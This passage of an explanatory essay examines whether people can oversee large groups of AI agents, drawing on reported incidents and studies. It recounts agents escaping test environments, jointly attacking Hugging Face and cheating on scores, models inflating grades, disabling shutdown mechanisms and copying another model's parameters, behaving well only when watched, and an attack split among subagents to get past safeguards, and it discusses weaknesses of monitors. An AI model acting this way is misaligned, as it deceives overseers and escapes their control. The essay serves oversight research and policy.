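A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI gave impossible tasks to a very persistent model. An agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task will eventually try things it shouldn't, and thousands of such agents will find more of them. A difference between the two models offers some support for this. About 10% of the transcripts from the board came from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of the attackers ran on it. These rounded figures imply that roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60% of those on the more persistent model. But some of the Sol agents may have stopped before the attack began.

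Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the agents on the German wiki had questions with answers and still cheated. Both incidents involved pressure to score well, whether from a time limit or an impossible task. Attributing the agents' behaviour to this pressure doesn't make Cotra's warning much less serious, since companies want persistent agents and will sometimes give them impossible tasks. But it does suggest that the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, a passing score, rather than an ambition of their own. OpenAI could test this by giving the same models only solvable tasks in a properly sealed environment and counting how many still looked for each other.

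Other critics consider both incidents mainly security failures. Willison calls an assumption behind the wiki agents' restrictions "quite naïve", because it had been wrong for some websites for decades. OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack that agents had gained control of an internal system. It paused some tests and replaced the system, then launched tens of thousands more agents. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins criticises OpenAI for putting publicity ahead of admitting fault when it announced the breach.

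California's attorney general made the security argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint blames inadequate testing and safeguards, and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The alleged incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges the models were running with reduced safeguards, but says their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

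Better isolation would probably have prevented both incidents, so the security argument is the most useful one for anyone planning the next test. But it doesn't explain why agents that discovered each other chose to cheat together, and it depends on the next barrier holding. According to the complaint, an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

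## Can people keep directing agents that direct each other?

People can still direct a large group of agents, but mostly by deciding in advance what it may do and by switching it off, because nobody can follow everything that hundreds of agents write to each other. A person can direct a group by setting its goal, approving particular actions, limiting its spending, reviewing its work and stopping it. All of these get harder as the group grows.

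### Where control weakens

The goal may be the only text in the system that a person wrote. Even a short request, such as Anthropic's example "buy me new shoes", implies a size and a budget that the agent has to infer. Agents can lose such a constraint each time they hand over work, as they did with the charity's ban on contacting suppliers. When agents work for different people, each person sets a goal for one agent, but nobody sets one for the group. The three agents that had to translate the same program into different languages had clear instructions, but these didn't cover the conflict between them.

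People may not have time to review every request for approval. If 100 agents each ask for permission once an hour, and each request takes three minutes to consider, every hour brings five hours of work. One person would have to decide each request in 36 seconds or keep the agents waiting. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect human approval to remain necessary for important actions but doubt that it will be enough, since a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving approval.

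If agents asked for approval only before dangerous actions, people would have fewer requests to review, but a harmful plan can consist entirely of steps that look harmless. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a hacking group that got past safeguards by dividing an attack among subagents. A person reviewing the parts one at a time could easily have approved them all.

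A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit the group's total spending. If every agent may create five subagents, three generations of subagents can bring the total to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With a limit of $20 each, they can spend $3,120. A program can prevent this by making subagents draw on their parent's budget. It's harder to stop agents from pooling separate budgets. For example, the agent that founded the OpenAI agents' message board handed its notes to an agent with a much larger budget, so its own limit didn't end the project.

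Review takes the most time. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week around the Hugging Face attack. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them.

Reading the agents' reasoning would take far longer. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. If these averaged a million tokens, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

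A reader can instead look at a random sample of 1% of the messages, which would take about two hours. If 500 of the 70,000 messages show the same bad habit, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one of them. But if a single message contains the stolen password that makes an attack possible, the reader has only a 1% chance of seeing it.

A company can stop a group of agents fairly dependably when it runs all of them. Most of the Hugging Face attackers stopped when their runs ended. Stopping only the agent that seems to be in charge isn't enough, because with a swarm "there's no head to cut off", as Morris (2026) writes in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*. Tomašev and colleagues say the system must keep track of every process an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can stop those too. The overseer should also clear any shared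 store, or the next agents may find the old notes and carry on. If the agents belong to many owners and run on many companies' computers, there may be nobody who can stop them all.

The decision to stop also has to come in time. DeepMind's cheating provers went through 34 problems in 27 minutes, so a person checking once an hour could have missed it. After OpenAI detected the escape in September, the training run reportedly continued for two hours.

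### AI supervisors

The usual remedy is to have other models, which read faster than people, watch the agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated systems may need the power to stop agents because people would react too slowly.

Suppose 70 of the 70,000 messages are harmful, and a supervising model catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 63 harmful messages and 699 harmless ones. At five minutes each, a person would need about 64 hours to review them, a third of the time it would take to skim everything. But more than nine in ten of the flagged messages are harmless, and the person never sees the seven harmful messages the model missed.

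The person also has to trust the supervisor. The Hugging Face investigators relied so heavily on agents to read transcripts that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, semi-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators were only trying to find out what had happened, but a supervisor's report often has consequences for the agent it describes, which may change what the supervisor writes.

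### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would do its job faithfully if doing so meant another model would be shut down. They gave a "critic" model work at a fictional company, either grading another agent or managing the server that held the other agent's parameters. The critic learned from records how well the two had worked together. In one scenario, the company's guidelines required a low grade because the accounts showed steady losses, and a low grade triggered the shutdown.

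All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other agent when acting as the critic, although the instructions never asked them to. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its parameters to another server. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. The models did more for agents they had worked well with, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused some tasks openly and called the shutdown unethical, which is easier for a person to deal with than a false grade.

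The study also suggests that an agent may be harder to stop when other agents are involved. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had information about another agent, compared with 1% when it didn't, so testing the model alone would have missed most of this behavior.

The exact rates are doubtful. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers ran that model again with the same setup, they also got different results, possibly because Google had altered the service.

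It's also doubtful that the models were loyal to other AIs. When the replication replaced the agent under review with a human employee who would be fired, the critics protected people about as much as they protected agents. This supports the view of Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, that the idea of solidarity between models is "a bit too anthropomorphic" (AI News, *AI models lie cheat and steal to protect other models*, 2026). The models may have learned too broad a rule against causing harm, one of the explanations Potter and colleagues consider, but the grade would still be wrong.

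Another objection is that the scenarios were artificial. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research from March 2026, which found that models in earlier experiments resisted shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of reaching the goal. Without such language, they almost never resisted. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, replies that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copy another model's parameters when running in the agent software that companies use.

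Still, the scenarios let the critic find out what its work would lead to, which a company could often prevent. The supervisor could score each answer without knowing the pass mark or the agent's history, and an ordinary program could then apply the rule. It would be worth testing whether this removes most of the inflation.

Song recommends monitoring what models write in their reasoning. In the replication, a model that sorted the transcripts judged that in 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for ignoring them. Someone who read that reasoning would probably have caught the misbehavior, but in a large group the reader will usually be another model.

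### Keep agents apart, or let them talk in the open?

Isolating agents from each other would probably have prevented both of OpenAI's incidents. Each agent would have to discover every trick for itself, so 1,200 attempts to cheat would remain separate problems. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep agents off the open internet. In their design, agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' output before it affected real systems.

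But isolation has to hold against every agent. Ajeya Cotra, another of the Hugging Face investigators, told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they still have the same motives. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and it may then tell the others.

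Complete isolation would also make many agents useless, so it suits tests better than products. An agent that books flights, for example, has to reach an airline. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that, unless something changes, a vast economy of agents will emerge by accident, probably with few barriers between it and the human economy.

Google DeepMind's researchers think that forbidding communication can backfire, because agents will set up hidden channels. They want developers to provide channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", according to The Indian Express. They also propose that the group make its own rules, and that penalties start small and grow harsher if an agent keeps breaking them. Under such penalties, an agent in their own experiment might have lost credit for a problem after a first false proof, and the right to submit proofs after a third.

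Open channels could make human review practical. A person doesn't have to read everything 100 agents write if agents that object to cheating, like the 24 in DeepMind's experiment, report it to an address that someone checks.

But those agents already had a public message board and a shared library, and the cheating spread anyway. The experiment had no sanctions, so we can't tell from it whether sanctions would have worked. OpenAI's agents did create channels when they had none, as the DeepMind researchers would expect, but they might not have used a monitored channel to plan a break-in. Hardly any of them considered alerting a person, though an official complaints address might have encouraged a few more to do so. DeepMind could repeat its experiment with someone reading the complaints and penalising proven cheats.

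### Train the agents, or change their surroundings?

Anthropic wants models to foresee how other agents will react, and to stop and defer to a person when it is unclear what they should do. Training has the advantage of applying wherever the agent works, including in situations nobody planned for. Claude Mythos 5 ended far more of the conflicts over the Python program with a truce than Anthropic's older models did, so such behaviour can improve.

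Agents that have learned to cooperate can also cooperate against people. Anderson expects cooperation without collusion to be difficult to achieve, and describes an incident in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents can also settle a conflict peacefully without deferring to anyone. Some of the Mythos 5 agents ended theirs with a contest that their users had never approved.

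Deferring to people also takes up their time. If 1,000 agents each ask one question a day and a person spends five minutes answering each, that adds up to about 83 hours, a day's work for more than ten people.

A company can also train only its own models. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) illustrate why this is a problem with 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If the ten go unpunished, fewer boats will turn back next time. Well-behaved agents face the same problem when they compete with agents that ignore the rules. Bariach and Law draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to end constant conflict by putting everyone under a common power, without needing to make individual people better.

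Tomašev and colleagues describe what such a power might look like in a market for agents. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. A record that nobody could alter would show who did what. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or pause the market if, for example, the number of transactions between agents rose suddenly. The exact triggers would be secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

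Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, a fee of a hundredth of a cent per request would have come to $240 for the 2.4 million requests, and one cent for an agent that made 100. For risky tasks, an agent would have to leave a deposit, which it would lose if caught skipping a safety check. If skipping the check saves the agent $100 and overseers catch one offence in five, the deposit must be more than $500 for skipping to lose money on average.

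A deposit won't deter an agent that already expects to lose it. OpenAI's agents recruited others for risky experiments by arguing that their runs were already worthless, and the same argument would work on such an agent. The deposit might still give the agent's owner, who would want the money back, a reason to watch the agent.

Someone also has to decide whether an agent has broken a rule. A program can do this for simple tasks, but for complex ones Tomašev and colleagues would use an AI judge. The penalty would then depend on the judgment of a model that might avoid penalizing other agents. They also acknowledge that safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones, and that anyone who captured the central system could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect. Many of the measures they propose still need to be developed.

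Isolation, open channels, training and market rules can operate together. Tomašev and colleagues argue that several imperfect defences can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. If they all relied on the same model to recognise harm, they would add little to each other because they would tend to miss the same harms.

### Should people stop building them?

AI safety researcher David Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, he compares a swarm to a beehive, which may be better understood as a single mind. The case for a halt can rest instead on a claim by Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND, who says in the same article that swarms can already do more than people can monitor, supervise and evaluate. If he is right, each new generation of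 models could widen the gap, and a halt would give people time to build the missing defences, though Chessen himself mentions only slowing down.

A halt to development wouldn't stop people from using existing models, though, and those models formed all the groups described so far. A halt would also delay useful work, such as medical research. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, is confident that people can stay in control, and compares AI to television and the internet. The comparison is weak because AI agents, unlike televisions, can recruit each other. But he also wants rules about who has access to AI and what they do with it, which is sensible.

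In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) would ban only large swarms, because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. This fits the limits on how much work people can review, but the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. The 16 agents that wrote the C compiler sent each other no messages and had to pass many tests, whereas a group of just three agents began sabotaging one another over one program. People could also easily get round a limit on numbers by dividing a swarm into small groups that read the same files.

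### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose 1,000 small shops use pricing agents, the agents learn to match each other's prices, and customers pay £1 million too much. No owner asked for this, and no agent proposed it in a message. Removing any one agent would barely have reduced the overpayment, so it makes little sense to call that agent the cause. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

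A court can't fine the agents, which own nothing and aren't legal persons. It could hold liable the agents' owners, the company that made the model, or the operator of the marketplace. If the owners share the loss equally, each owes £1,000, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. If the customers can demand the full sum from any one owner, a shop could go bankrupt over a harm it did little to cause. Hammond and colleagues also pointed out that existing law may not cover every form of collusion between AI systems, so what the agents did may not be an offence.

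Tomašev and colleagues take company law as a precedent. When many employees each contribute to a disaster, the law can hold the firm liable without finding one guilty employee. They suggest that the law could treat a group of agents similarly, with insurance to compensate people when responsibility is unclear. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them, which would give owners a reason to be careful before anything went wrong.

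This works best when all the agents have one owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, so California could sue the company without first establishing what each of the 700 had done. The shops' agents have no common owner, and unless someone required it, they would have nothing comparable to a firm's assets, directors and list of employees. This is a good reason to require registration and insurance for entry to a market, though neither would help with agents that trade outside it.

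### What companies changed after the incidents

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had slowed development of new frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). It also helped organise an open letter in which more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, warned that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for larger AI-powered cyberattacks.

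These steps address groups only indirectly. Stronger barriers make it harder for agents to make contact, but they don't change what agents do once they've found each other. The letter is about defending against attacks, whether they come from one agent or a thousand. To test for group behaviour before release, a company would have to give many copies of a model a difficult task and a way to communicate, and see what they did. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published experiments of roughly this kind as research.

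Cotra told Axios that companies, researchers and governments need to develop minimum standards so that models no longer have an incentive to cheat on tests, and that someone has to enforce those standards on every company. Without enforcement, a company that spends months testing its agents in groups will fall behind competitors that test theirs only one at a time.
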